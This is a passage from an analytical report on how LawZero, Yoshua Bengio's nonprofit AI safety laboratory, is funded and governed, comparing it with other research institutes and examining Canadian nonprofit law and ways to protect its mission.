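| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| How long the reserve lasts | | 3 months | about 5 months | 3 years |

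If the government stops paying, the laboratory runs out of money in three months. Dismissing half the staff delays this by only about two months, because the laboratory still has to pay for its computing contract. To run on donations alone, it would have to get out of that contract and shrink from 200 people to about 50. By contrast, if a donor who gave C$3 million a year left, the reserve could cover the gap for five years.

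If the government paid the laboratory C$15 million every quarter, a three-month delay in one payment would use up the whole reserve, even if the government never withdrew its funding. An official who could delay a payment by asking for more evidence that the laboratory had met a milestone would therefore have considerable power over it, even without seeking that power.

The last column shows why it helps to have two governments as funders. If each pays half and only one leaves, the laboratory loses half its staff but has three years to find another backer. LawZero gets this protection only if Canada and Germany decide separately whether to keep paying. They negotiated their support together, and nothing in the announcement shows whether one country's payments depend on the other's. The location rule also weakens the protection, because LawZero may not be able to use Canadian money to keep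 the Berlin office open if Germany withdraws.

The governments also have something to lose, because both ministers have publicly associated themselves with Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in the field. If he resigned and accused them of interfering, the embarrassment could be worse for them than losing the money. That gives LawZero some bargaining power, although much of it depends on one person's reputation.

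### "Canadian terms" and technological sovereignty

In its report on the C$300 million, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit repeated LawZero's claim at launch that it was insulated from government pressures. The ministers described the project differently. Solomon said the investment would ensure that Canada builds the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms", using systems that reflect the country's values and protect its interests. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of helping Canadian industries compete. Wildberger said Germany was strengthening its technological sovereignty, which usually means a country's ability to use and control important technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

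Ministers have to justify spending to their voters, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the agreements require. But LawZero adopted the same language. Its announcement refers to an "urgent need for sovereign leadership" in AI, and Bengio welcomed the improvement in both countries' technological sovereignty in his statement. A year earlier, when it announced the Gates grant, LawZero had said people should cultivate AI as "a global public good".

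The aims of providing a global public good and strengthening national sovereignty are compatible in some cases. A country that buys its AI from a few American companies has little say in how those companies train it, and a laboratory in Montreal or Berlin would give it another source. The aims conflict when LawZero has to decide who may use the results. A global public good should be available to everyone who can use it safely, including a foreign rival, while a government pursuing sovereignty may want to restrict access to keep a national advantage.

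According to AFP, the commitment came as unpredictable US trade and foreign policy was pushing Canada and the European Union closer together. On the day of the announcement, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed making Canada an associated member of the EU. LawZero benefited from this interest in new alliances, but its funders' priorities could change for reasons unrelated to its research. Both countries must also hold national elections by 2029.

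### Independence from investors, dependence on states

Public money frees LawZero from the pressure that Bengio worried about most. Canada and Germany receive no shares and no claim on future profits, so they do not need LawZero to sell an unsafe product quickly to recover their money. Solomon told the conference that no country could take on such a project alone. The two democracies each pay about half, so neither can set LawZero's terms simply by being its only public funder. The Canadian government has also shown some interest in restraint. TVN24 reports that, two days before the announcement, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a world body, independent of the companies, to oversee the AI industry.

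The arrangement is also fairly close to Bengio's 2023 proposal, although only two countries are funding a single laboratory. It lacks the ban on seeking military or economic dominance that he expected joint negotiation to produce. The Canadian and German alliance openly seeks economic advantage, and LawZero's announcement doesn't mention a ban on military use.

The less favourable reading is that LawZero has replaced dependence on investors with dependence on governments. Investors predictably want profit, whereas a government may want jobs one year and help for its intelligence services the next. A company can sometimes replace an unhappy investor by selling shares to another, but a nonprofit laboratory has few possible replacements for a funder that pays C$30 million a year. Other governments would probably make their own demands about location and sovereignty.

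The second reading seems more accurate for the near future because of the amounts. If Canada and Germany pay the full C$300 million, they will have supplied about 86% of the combined total of that money and the US$35 million announced earlier, leaving aside later gifts of unknown size. LawZero's independence therefore now depends on the wording of two funding agreements and on what happens when they expire. This does not mean that either government will misuse its position, or that LawZero would have been freer with venture capital.

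Some terms would make the claim of insulation more credible. The governments could commit to several years of payments, cancellable only for fraud or insolvency. They could leave publication and licensing decisions to LawZero, rule out military use, and have an agency at arm's length from ministers judge whether it has met its milestones. They could also let LawZero build a reserve, since in the example above C$60 million in savings would give the laboratory a full year to find another funder. An endowment, a fund from which LawZero spent only the investment income, would remove the need for renewal. But at a 4% return, an endowment would need C$1.5 billion to provide C$60 million a year, and that is five times what Canada and Germany have offered.

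## How earlier donor-funded research institutes kept or lost their independence

A research institute can refuse an unwelcome offer only as long as it can pay its staff without the money. How long it can do so depends mainly on whether it is funded by an endowment, many separate grants, one founder's fortune, donated computing or a fixed pledge. Two institutes in biology and three in AI have tried these arrangements.

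### The Howard Hughes endowment

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), one of the largest private supporters of biomedical research in the United States, pays for its work from its own investments. The aviator and businessman Howard Hughes created it in 1953, gave it all the shares of his defence company, Hughes Aircraft, and made himself its only trustee. Until he died in 1976, the institute spent at most a few million dollars a year despite owning a very valuable company, and US tax officials suspected that it existed mainly to reduce Hughes's taxes.

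The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gained its independence only after its founder had died and its board had sold his company. Hughes left neither a valid will nor a successor as trustee, and after years of litigation a Delaware court appointed a new board in 1984. The trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors the next year for about US$5 billion and invested the proceeds. They choose their own successors, so no donor, university or government has a vote.

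The endowment is now worth roughly US$25 billion, and HHMI spends around US$1 billion a year. It can promise scientists seven years of support and let them change direction within that period. But an endowment does not remove every pressure. In early 2025, HHMI abruptly ended a US$60 million programme that helped universities keep students from under-represented groups in science. Critics saw the decision as a concession to the Trump administration, which was attacking diversity programmes at the time. Even a government that does not fund an institute can threaten its tax status or the universities where its scientists work.

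### How large an endowment has to be

The endowment that an institute needs is its annual budget divided by the share of the endowment it spends each year. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, and at that rate:

- a budget of US$200 million needs US$200 million ÷ 0.05 = US$4 billion
- a budget of US$2 billion needs US$2 billion ÷ 0.05 = US$40 billion.

HHMI's endowment would support about US$1.25 billion a year at this rate, so even HHMI could not cover the larger budget. In 2024 it announced it would spend US$500 million on AI for biology over ten years, or US$50 million a year. Few donors could endow a laboratory at the lower figure, and almost none at the higher one.

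### The Broad Institute's many funders

The Broad Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studies genomes and disease and relies on gifts and public grants. The businessman Eli Broad and his wife, Edythe, announced a first gift of US$100 million in 2003, and Harvard and MIT opened the institute the following year. The Broads treated it as an experiment and gave another US$100 million in 2005. In 2008 they promised a US$400 million endowment, which allowed the institute to become a nonprofit separate from the universities. The presidents of Harvard and MIT sit on its board.

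At a 5% payout, a US$400 million endowment provides US$20 million a year, a few per cent of the Broad Institute's budget, which exceeds US$500 million. Federal agencies, companies, foundations and other donors supply most of the rest. Having many funders protects the Broad, because a committee that rejects one project takes away only a small part of the budget. The institute also changed leaders without a funding crisis in 2021, when its founding director, Eric Lander, left to become President Biden's science adviser and Todd Golub, another founding scientist, took over.

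Having many funders protects an institute's independence only while they decide separately. American science agencies normally award grants one at a time, on the advice of outside scientists. But in 2025 the Trump administration froze or ended thousands of research grants, including most of Harvard's. In such a case, an institute with 100 federal grants may be almost as exposed as one with a single grant. LawZero could face the same risk if Canada and Germany act together.

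### The Allen Institute for AI and its founder's fortune

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, is the closest precedent for LawZero. It trains its own language models and has about 200 staff, roughly the size LawZero hopes to reach. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen launched it in 2014 and funded it through his company, Vulcan. His estate kept funding it after he died in 2018. Ai2 publishes the code, data and training methods behind its models, whereas most developers of "open" models release little more than the weights.

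Allen did not leave Ai2 enough money to fund itself. According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, which collects Ai2's tax filings, the institute's spending rose from US$43.6 million in 2021 to US$145.4 million in 2024. Contributions made up at least 99% of its revenue in each of those years. At the end of 2023, its net assets would have covered about two months of spending. A large surplus in 2024 raised that to nearly seven months. Both figures may be too high, because net assets can include equipment and money that donors have reserved for particular projects.

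Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a US$3.1 billion foundation that was created on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. Allen's sister, Jody, leads his estate and chairs the Fund's board. She also sits on Ai2's board, where ProPublica first lists her as a director in 2024, so she has a vote at both the funder and the institute that depends on it.

In March 2026, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the technology news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft then hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team. It also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Ai2's Olmo language models; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating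 officer. GeekWire reported that at least nine colleagues had joined Farhadi at Microsoft by May.

People with knowledge of the situation gave GeekWire another reason for the departures. They said the Fund was replacing its general annual support with a system that required Ai2 to submit proposals, and they expected the new system to favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the Fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its wider strategy. Both reasons may be true. Farhadi wanted more computing than Ai2 could have bought under either system, and the new system made the future of model-building at Ai2 less certain for those who stayed.

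Ai2's board decides what its researchers study when the institute receives general support. If the Fund pays for individual proposals instead, it makes that decision project by project, and it can end the training of large models by not funding it, without replacing a director or rewriting the mission. A charter can define an institute's purpose without preventing a funder from choosing which parts of it continue.

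Allen's fortune was large enough to prevent this. A 5% payout on US$3.1 billion is US$155 million a year, slightly more than Ai2 spent in 2024. If Ai2 had owned that money, its board could have kept paying for models as long as it wished. Instead, the Fund for Science and Technology plans to give away at least US$500 million over four years for bioscience, the environment and AI. That minimum averages US$125 million a year across all recipients, less than Ai2 alone spent in 2024. The Fund may become much richer, because Allen left instructions to sell his sports teams for charity. GeekWire gives a reported value of US$4.25 billion for the Portland Trail Blazers deal and an expected price above US$9 billion for the Seattle Seahawks. The sales would make more money available to Ai2 but would not give it any more control.

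The Fund's preference is defensible. Hilf said Ai2's own board had to consider whether keeping up with technology companies was the best use of philanthropic money, and the same money might do more good in conservation or medicine. But a funder's preferences can change with its staff. The Fund's first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, left in May 2026, nine months after the public launch, and gave no reason.

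GeekWire reported in 2023 that Ai2 was widening its sources of funding and earning more from its start-up incubator. Ai2 spent only US$1.86 million in federal money in 2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of federal audits. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised US$75 million and Nvidia US$77 million for a five-year project to build open models for science. The two contributions average about US$30 million a year, a fifth of Ai2's 2024 spending, although part of the money supports teams at four universities.

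This restricted money proved more stable than the founder's fortune. The project continued after Hajishirzi, one of its leaders, left, and GeekWire reported in May that Ai2 had started using its new computing cluster near Austin, Texas. A new chief executive or a different funder cannot easily redirect a five-year award for a named project.

The award also reflects its backers' aims. The NSF presented it as a way to "enhance America's global AI dominance", and the cluster runs on Nvidia's chips. In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about US$5 million more, plus US$1.8 million in cloud credits. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the gift is for turning NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 may have wanted to do this anyway, and the sum is less than 5% of its 2024 spending. But if general support shrinks, donors will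 decide more of what Ai2 works on through gifts like this.

Ai2 has kept its legal independence and its practice of publishing everything. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said on Ai2's blog in May that open models remained fundamental to its work, and at the end of November Ai2 began a week of fully open releases. But it has lost a group of leading researchers and some of its freedom to choose its own research.

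### EleutherAI's volunteers and borrowed processors

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It had no founding gift, but Google lent it processors through a research programme, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B, the group's largest model, released in February 2022. Without a payroll, EleutherAI needed very little money, but it could train only the models its suppliers were willing to support.

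EleutherAI's volunteers could also leave at any time. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, helped start Conjecture, an AI safety company, in 2022, and others took jobs at commercial laboratories. Those who remained set up a nonprofit in 2023, with support from companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, and hired staff. Under its executive director, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI shifted from building larger models to studying how models learn and behave, which takes far less computing power.

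EleutherAI has continued to publish openly. In 2025, it and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with two models trained on it, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). EleutherAI's freedom depends on its low costs, so a company can withdraw support for a large training run but has little other leverage. LawZero can't copy this approach if it wants a Predictor that can judge the strongest commercial agents.

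### Kyutai's pledge

Patel (2023) reported at its launch that Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris, would have a fixed total of €300 million. Iliad, the telecoms group of Xavier Niel, and CMA CGM, the shipping group of Rodolphe Saadé, promised €100 million each, and Eric Schmidt promised an undisclosed amount. In its announcement, Kyutai (2023) described its mission as research "that benefits to all via open science" and thanked Schmidt Sciences, later a donor to LawZero. Iliad's cloud company, Scaleway, would also provide Nvidia processors at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*.

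Paquette (2026) recalls in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* that the three backers promised to invest the €300 million by 2027. Over four years that comes to €75 million a year, a generous sum for a small laboratory. Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l’IA américaine*, found about 20 employees working without the means or salaries of the technology giants. By September 2026 Kyutai had about 30 researchers. Such a pledge frees a laboratory from yearly negotiations, but the laboratory's bargaining position weakens as the final payment approaches. As an endowment, the same €300 million would have provided only €15 million a year.

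In December 2025, before the pledge ran out, a voice AI company called Gradium spun out of Kyutai with US$70 million. Its investors included Schmidt, Niel and Saadé, all of whom had backed the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel Back French AI Voice Startup Gradium* (2025). Science|Business reported that Gradium planned to build on the laboratory's research. Gradium's law firm, Goodwin (2026), says that Kyutai's founding team started the company and that it had raised over US$100 million by July 2026, with Nvidia among the new investors.

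In September 2026, Kyutai launched a commercial arm, Kyutai Transfer, which will market the laboratory's technology to companies (Musset, 2026, *Kyutai, le laboratoire d’IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial*). Its income could help the research continue after 2027, and Kyutai remains a nonprofit. But the donors have now invested in a business that draws on research they funded as philanthropists. When Kyutai needs a new pledge, the people it is most likely to ask will have a financial reason to prefer some projects over others.

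### The five institutes compared

The figures for HHMI and the Broad are rounded, and Kyutai's is an average of its pledge.

| Institute | Founding money | Annual spending | Board | What happened when money or leaders changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | Hughes Aircraft shares, sold for about US$5 billion in 1985 | About US$1 billion | Trustees choose their successors | Gained independence after its founder's death |
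| Broad | US$100 million, followed by larger gifts | Over US$500 million | Includes the presidents of Harvard and MIT | Passed smoothly to a new director in 2021 |
| Ai2 | Paul Allen's continuing support | US$145.4 million (2024) | Includes Jody Allen, who chairs its main funder | Lost its chief executive and leading researchers in 2026 |
| EleutherAI | None; volunteers and donated computing | Small, apart from donated computing | Its own researchers run the organisation | Founders left; it turned to cheaper research |
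| Kyutai | Pledge of about €300 million | About €75 million | The three donors are its co-founders | Founding researchers started a company; the laboratory added a commercial arm |

HHMI can refuse a funder's offer indefinitely. The Broad can refuse one from almost any single funder, but not from the whole US government. At the end of 2024, Ai2 had enough money to operate for about seven months without new funding. Kyutai has funding until its backers finish paying what they pledged. EleutherAI can keep refusing offers for a long time because it needs so little money.

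These differences in independence are only loosely related to who has the formal power to appoint directors. Harvard and MIT have seats at the Broad but don't control its budget, while the Fund for Science and Technology can redirect Ai2 through its grants, whoever sits on the board. Independence can be weakest when a founder has complete formal control, as it was at HHMI in its first two decades.

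### Where the comparison with biology fails

HHMI and the Broad show that a rich nonprofit can do excellent science for decades in a field where costs rise slowly. The price of American biomedical research usually rises by about 2% to 4% a year, and some important costs have fallen. Reading a human genome cost about US$100 million in 2001 and under US$1,000 two decades later.

Suppose an institute has an endowment of US$4 billion that earns 8% a year, which is US$320 million in the first year. If the institute spends US$200 million at the end of that year, the endowment grows by US$120 million, or 3%. If costs also rise by 3% a year, the institute can pay them forever. If the budget doubles every year instead, the endowment falls to about US$2.3 billion after four years, and the institute cannot pay the fifth year's bill of US$3.2 billion.

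A gift ten times as large, US$40 billion, keeps the institute running only four years longer. With the same starting budget of US$200 million, it fails in the ninth year, when it has about US$20 billion and needs US$51 billion. It is reasonable to assume that the budget doubles every year if the laboratory insists on matching the largest training runs, whose cost has more than doubled in a typical year over the past decade.

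Computing, like genome sequencing, becomes cheaper, but AI companies respond by buying much more of it because the strongest model defines the frontier. A biologist's discovery of the cause of a disease still stands even if a company has ten times the budget, but a laboratory that builds language models on a fixed annual budget falls further behind each year, even if its models are excellent.

Endowed money once helped a public research project compete with a private company. In May 1998, a new company, later called Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome before the international public project. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity with a large endowment, doubled its funding for the British part of the project. The public laboratories kept their data open, and both sides announced their draft genomes together in 2000. Wellcome could estimate the cost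 of finishing because the human genome has a fixed length, but frontier AI has no comparable endpoint.

The analogy therefore fits some of LawZero's work better than the rest. Testing whether small Predictors are more honest than ordinary models of the same size is much like biology, since the results would still be useful after companies train larger models. A slowly growing budget could support such experiments for years. But LawZero would have to keep improving a guardrail for the newest commercial agents as those agents improve, and being an independent research institute would not by itself provide the money for that.

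### How close the AI institutes came to the frontier

All three AI institutes trained models that other researchers took seriously, but none has kept up with the largest companies. Multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it processes in training gives a rough measure of the computing used. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters and processed about 470 billion tokens, so by this measure it took less than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 almost two years earlier. It was still the largest model of its standard type that anyone could download when it was released. Two months later, Google announced PaLM, which had taken about 45 times as much computing as GPT-NeoX-20B.

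Ai2 came closer with Tülu 3 405B, which it made by further training Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Tülu 3 405B rivalled models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on several benchmarks, according to an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. Meta had used roughly 33 times as much computing to train the Llama model as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model that Ai2 trained itself and released in March 2025. Ai2's best result thus depended on Meta's decision to release the weights of a very expensive model.

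Clark maintains that Ai2's projects show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". That is plausible for new methods, and for tasks where good data and clever training can make up for size. It is much harder to defend for general-purpose models, and Ai2's board chair doubted that a nonprofit could keep pace at the largest scale. Some useful work doesn't need an enormous model, though. For example, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent with only 4 billion parameters, which Ai2 trained entirely in simulated search environments and released on 1 December 2026.

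Kyutai chose a field in which a small team could lead. In July 2024 it demonstrated Moshi, a voice assistant that can listen and speak at the same time, a few weeks before OpenAI began releasing a comparable feature to customers. Moshi's main language model had about 7 billion parameters. Moshi's success made the research attractive to investors, and voice AI became Gradium's business. A nonprofit can specialise to avoid the cost of competing at the frontier of general AI, but if its research proves commercially valuable, the researchers may no longer need a nonprofit to fund it.

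LawZero has fewer ways to avoid training a large model of its own. Adapting an open model, as Ai2 did with Llama, would mean giving up the mathematical guarantees. If its guardrail has to interpret plans made by the most capable agents, a small model for one narrow task may not be enough.

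## The board, the members and the legal limits on changing the mission

A funder can set the terms of a grant, but LawZero's directors decide whether to accept them. LawZero (2026) announced its board on 15 January 2026, seven months after the launch:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, an organisation for adolescent girls living in poverty
- Yoshua Bengio
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the Supreme Court of California
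- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, president and chief executive of Mila
- Sir John Rose, chief executive of Rolls-Royce Group from 1996 to 2011 and now an adviser to Rothschild & Co

### What the directors and advisers do

Bengio is the only director who also works for LawZero. Sam Ramadori, who runs it with him as co-president and executive director, has no seat, so the five outside directors can easily outvote management. But Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board. If the board had to judge whether an agent built from the Predictor was safe, the other five would depend on Bengio, his staff or outside experts. LawZero's *Team* page lists some such outside experts: the heads of METR and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

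A Global Advisory Council works alongside the board. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was its first member, and Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined in March. Their posts are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026). LawZero calls them "governors", but an advisory council has no legal power over a corporation unless the corporation's rules grant it some.

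LawZero made the two bodies jointly responsible for overseeing its strategy and keeping it true to its mission. Their priorities for 2026 were fundraising, the strategy for obtaining computing power and a larger international presence. These priorities can conflict with protecting the mission, because a director who has spent months persuading a government or a chip maker to help will find it harder to reject the terms of the offer. Large charities often reduce this problem by having a separate committee of directors review major gifts.

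### Ties to Mila and Anthropic

Two of the six directors have posts at Mila, LawZero's operating partner. Pisano is its chief executive, and Bengio is its scientific adviser. BetaKit reports that many of LawZero's researchers also have connections to the institute. These ties helped the new organisation hire quickly and get established. But the two nonprofits have different interests when they negotiate the price of shared services, decide who owns an invention by someone who works for both, or apply for the same public funding. Mila also depends on the federal and Quebec governments, which could make Pisano reluctant to oppose a minister on LawZero's behalf.

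Canada's federal law on nonprofit corporations restricts directors who are also directors or officers of the other party to an important contract, or who have a material interest in that party. They must disclose this and normally may not vote on the contract. Pisano would therefore have to abstain on a major agreement with Mila. It is less clear whether the rule applies to Bengio, because an adviser is not necessarily an officer.

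Cuéllar had a tie to Anthropic, whose products LawZero hopes to monitor. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January, six days after LawZero presented its board, that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. LawZero still listed him as a director in March, so he held both positions for at least six weeks. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations (San Francisco Daily Journal, *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, 6 August 2026).

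It is unclear whether he was still on LawZero's board by then. In June, LawZero's team page listed a chair and three other directors besides Bengio, one fewer than in March. Someone may have resigned, or the list may have been incomplete. Anthropic did not mention LawZero when it announced his new job.

As a trustee, Cuéllar had no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Canadian rule on contracts might not have covered him. As an Anthropic executive, he would clearly have to abstain if LawZero's board voted on selling Anthropic a guardrail. But many decisions that affect Anthropic involve no contract. LawZero's directors might discuss whether to publish a study of Claude's failures, whether to build an agent that competes with Claude, or what to tell a government about regulation. On those questions, a director has a general duty to act honestly and in LawZero's best interests, but the statute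 doesn't automatically bar the director from voting. LawZero would need its own stricter policy, such as barring employees of AI developers from its board.

### The members elect the board

BLG, a Canadian law firm, lists among its work the establishment of LawZero as a not-for-profit corporation. Such a corporation can be formed under the federal Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act or under a provincial statute, and each province has its own, as Charity Law Group's *What is a Nonprofit Organization in Canada?* explains. LawZero and BLG have described the legal form without naming the statute. Council on Foundations (2021) notes that the provincial rules on creating nonprofits seldom differ substantially. Quebec's law on nonprofit companies is much older than the federal Act, but both require a two-thirds vote to change the purposes.

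Under the federal Act, a nonprofit has members instead of shareholders. The members vote on a few important matters, and the directors manage everything else.

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a director, for up to four years | Members | More than half of votes cast |
| Remove a director early | Members | More than half of votes cast |
| Change the purposes | Members | At least two-thirds of votes cast |
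| Sell all or nearly all assets outside normal activities | Members | At least two-thirds of votes cast |
| Set the research plan, accept a grant, hire or dismiss managers | Directors | Normally more than half of directors present |

A nonprofit may have thousands of members or only one. Many Canadian nonprofits make their directors the only members, so the directors re-elect themselves. LawZero named its directors in its January and March announcements but did not name its members. The six well-known directors might therefore have full control of LawZero, or someone else might be able to remove them. For example, if the only member were Bengio or Mila (the institute that Pisano runs), that member could replace the entire board.

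A federal nonprofit must file its articles, which contain its purposes, and its by-laws, which set out how it makes decisions. Anyone can order copies from Corporations Canada, the federal registry. The public has no general right to see its member list, board minutes or conflict-of-interest policy. Funding agreements are normally private too, although someone could request the Canadian one under Canada's access-to-information law.

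### What regulators and courts can enforce

Corporations Canada checks that federal nonprofits follow the Act, including its requirements to hold annual meetings and file documents. The official in charge can ask a court to order compliance, but has no authority to decide whether a new research plan is wise. Members, directors and former directors can also go to court if the corporation breaks its articles or treats them unfairly. Donors and the general public can do so only if the judge accepts them as suitable complainants.

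Tax law adds a second supervisor. Canada distinguishes registered charities, which can issue tax receipts to donors, from other nonprofit organisations. An organisation can't be both, according to McMaster University Library's *Corporations Canada*. Separate public registers cover charities and federal corporations. LawZero calls itself a "nonprofit startup", which does not establish whether it is a registered charity.

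The Canada Revenue Agency supervises both registered charities and other nonprofits but has much more control over charities. A registered charity must pursue purposes that the law recognises as charitable, such as advancing education or relieving poverty, and the agency can fine it or revoke its registration if it stops doing so. For other nonprofits, the agency mainly checks that they don't operate for profit or pass income to their members. If LawZero is a charity, it would take a serious legal risk by becoming a supplier of commercial agents. But a charity could still research agents and publish the results, and the agency couldn't overrule the board of either kind of organisation because its AI was unsafe.

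### Counting the votes

The number of people needed to switch LawZero from building non-agentic AI to building agents depends on whether the purposes in its articles rule agents out. If those purposes are broad, such as "to advance safe AI for the public good", building an agent is an ordinary research decision that the directors can make alone. LawZero has already changed the public description of its aim in this direction. A website description has no special legal protection, so managers can rewrite it without asking the members.

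Unless the by-laws set another number, more than half of the directors must attend a meeting for its decisions to count, so a board of six needs four. Approving the agent takes three votes if four directors attend and four votes if all six do. A three-three tie leaves the existing plan in place unless the by-laws give the chair an extra vote.

Now suppose that the articles allow only non-agentic AI, so the members have to change them first, and that the directors are the only members. The numbers below apply when everyone present votes.

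| Directors in office | Number voting | Votes to change the research plan | Votes to change the purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

When all six vote, the two-thirds rule gives no extra protection, because two-thirds and a simple majority both require four votes. When five vote, the rule requires one more vote than a simple majority. If LawZero did have only five directors by June, two of them could have changed the research plan at a poorly attended meeting. OpenAI's board also had six members in November 2023, when four of them dismissed its chief executive, though he returned within days.

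The result is very different if the members are a larger group, separate from the directors. With 60 members voting, 40 would have to agree to new purposes, and the directors would have to argue their case to people who didn't work with them every month. But a company or a political group could recruit supporters to join a large membership, so the by-laws would need rules on who may become a member.

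The directors could also avoid a vote on changing the purposes by interpreting the existing ones broadly. An agent can be built around a Predictor that has no goals, so a board that wanted an agent could argue that it was still developing non-agentic AI and had only added ordinary software. A judge would then have to decide what "non-agentic" means, which AI researchers disagree about.

### Five ways to lock the mission

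A purposes clause is the simplest legal limit on changing the mission, and how well it works depends on its wording. A clause that said only "safe AI" would allow almost any project that the directors sincerely believed in. A clause could instead ban specific acts, such as releasing software that chooses and carries out actions without human approval. Courts could apply a precise ban more easily, but it may become outdated. If researchers found that a certain kind of agent was safer than a Predictor that anyone could query, LawZero would have to change its articles before it could build one. The members can undo a purposes clause with a two-thirds vote, and a board that favors a change can weaken the clause without a vote by reading it loosely.

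A nonprofit can raise the threshold for changing its purposes above two-thirds. Suppose LawZero's articles required five of six members to approve new purposes, and only four were in favour. The four could not change the purposes, but they could remove the two dissenters from the board, because the federal Act does not let the articles require more than a simple majority to remove a director. If the by-laws also ended a person's membership when they left the board, the four supporters would be the only members left and could approve the new purposes unanimously. The two dissenters would have to sue LawZero to ask a court to reverse this.

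LawZero could close this gap by separating membership from seats on the board. The articles should also require five votes to lower or remove the five-vote requirement. Otherwise the four might try to delete it with an ordinary two-thirds vote and then change the purposes.

LawZero could protect its purposes more strongly by creating a class of membership with a single outside member, such as a university or a foundation, and requiring that member's consent to any change in them. The other members could not abolish this veto by themselves, because the federal Act gives a class of members its own vote on changes to its rights. The German search engine Ecosia has had a similar arrangement since 2018, when it gave the Purpose Foundation a veto over any sale of the company.

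Only the guardian can give up such a veto, so the choice of guardian matters. Mila would be a poor choice because its chief executive already sits on the board. A government might use the veto to keep the technology at home, and a foundation's views could change as its staff changed. A guardian that didn't understand the research might also block a change that made the system safer, and the members would have no easy way around it. The veto also doesn't cover decisions that don't need the guardian's consent, including a research plan that slowly drifts away from the mission.

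LawZero could also forbid the transfer of its assets. The federal Act already requires a two-thirds vote of the members before a nonprofit can sell, lease or exchange nearly all its property, unless the transaction is part of its normal activities. That rule was designed for assets like buildings and businesses. It might not cover giving a company a copy of the Predictor's weights, because LawZero would still own the original and could describe the licence as a normal part of its work. To be effective, a ban would have to cover copies, licences and remote access as well as sales.

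The members could repeal a bar on transfers like any other part of the articles. Even if they kept it, the law generally protects an outsider who deals in good faith with a corporation that is breaking its own articles. A court might order LawZero's directors to pay damages, but it couldn't remove a company's knowledge of how to train the model, and it would struggle to prove that every copy of the weights had been deleted.

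A funder can protect the mission by contract. Canada and Germany could require LawZero to repay its funding if it released an agent without an independent safety review or gave the weights to a military. They have announced no such conditions. LawZero's directors and members could not change such a promise, called a covenant, on their own. But the funder could waive it, perhaps because a new minister wants what it forbids. Requiring both governments to agree would make a waiver less likely.

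A company could also offer LawZero enough money to make breaking a covenant worthwhile. If LawZero had received the full C$300 million and had to repay all of it for breaking the covenant, it could sell an exclusive licence for C$1 billion, repay both governments and keep C$700 million. A court order blocking the deal would protect the mission better than a right to repayment, but the governments would have to ask for it in time. Most covenants also end a few years after the last payment, which may be about when the technology becomes valuable.

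The outside veto is the hardest of these safeguards for LawZero's own leaders to undo. It works best with a bar on transfers, because the guardian would then have a say before the weights left LawZero's control.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried a more ambitious kind of guardian, which elects directors instead of vetoing decisions. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It has ordinary investors, but its directors must balance the investors' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware lets stockholders, but not the wider public meant to benefit, sue to enforce this duty.

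The company's founders worried that this duty alone would not be enough. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special class of shares, Class T, for it to hold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Class T shares let the trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic.

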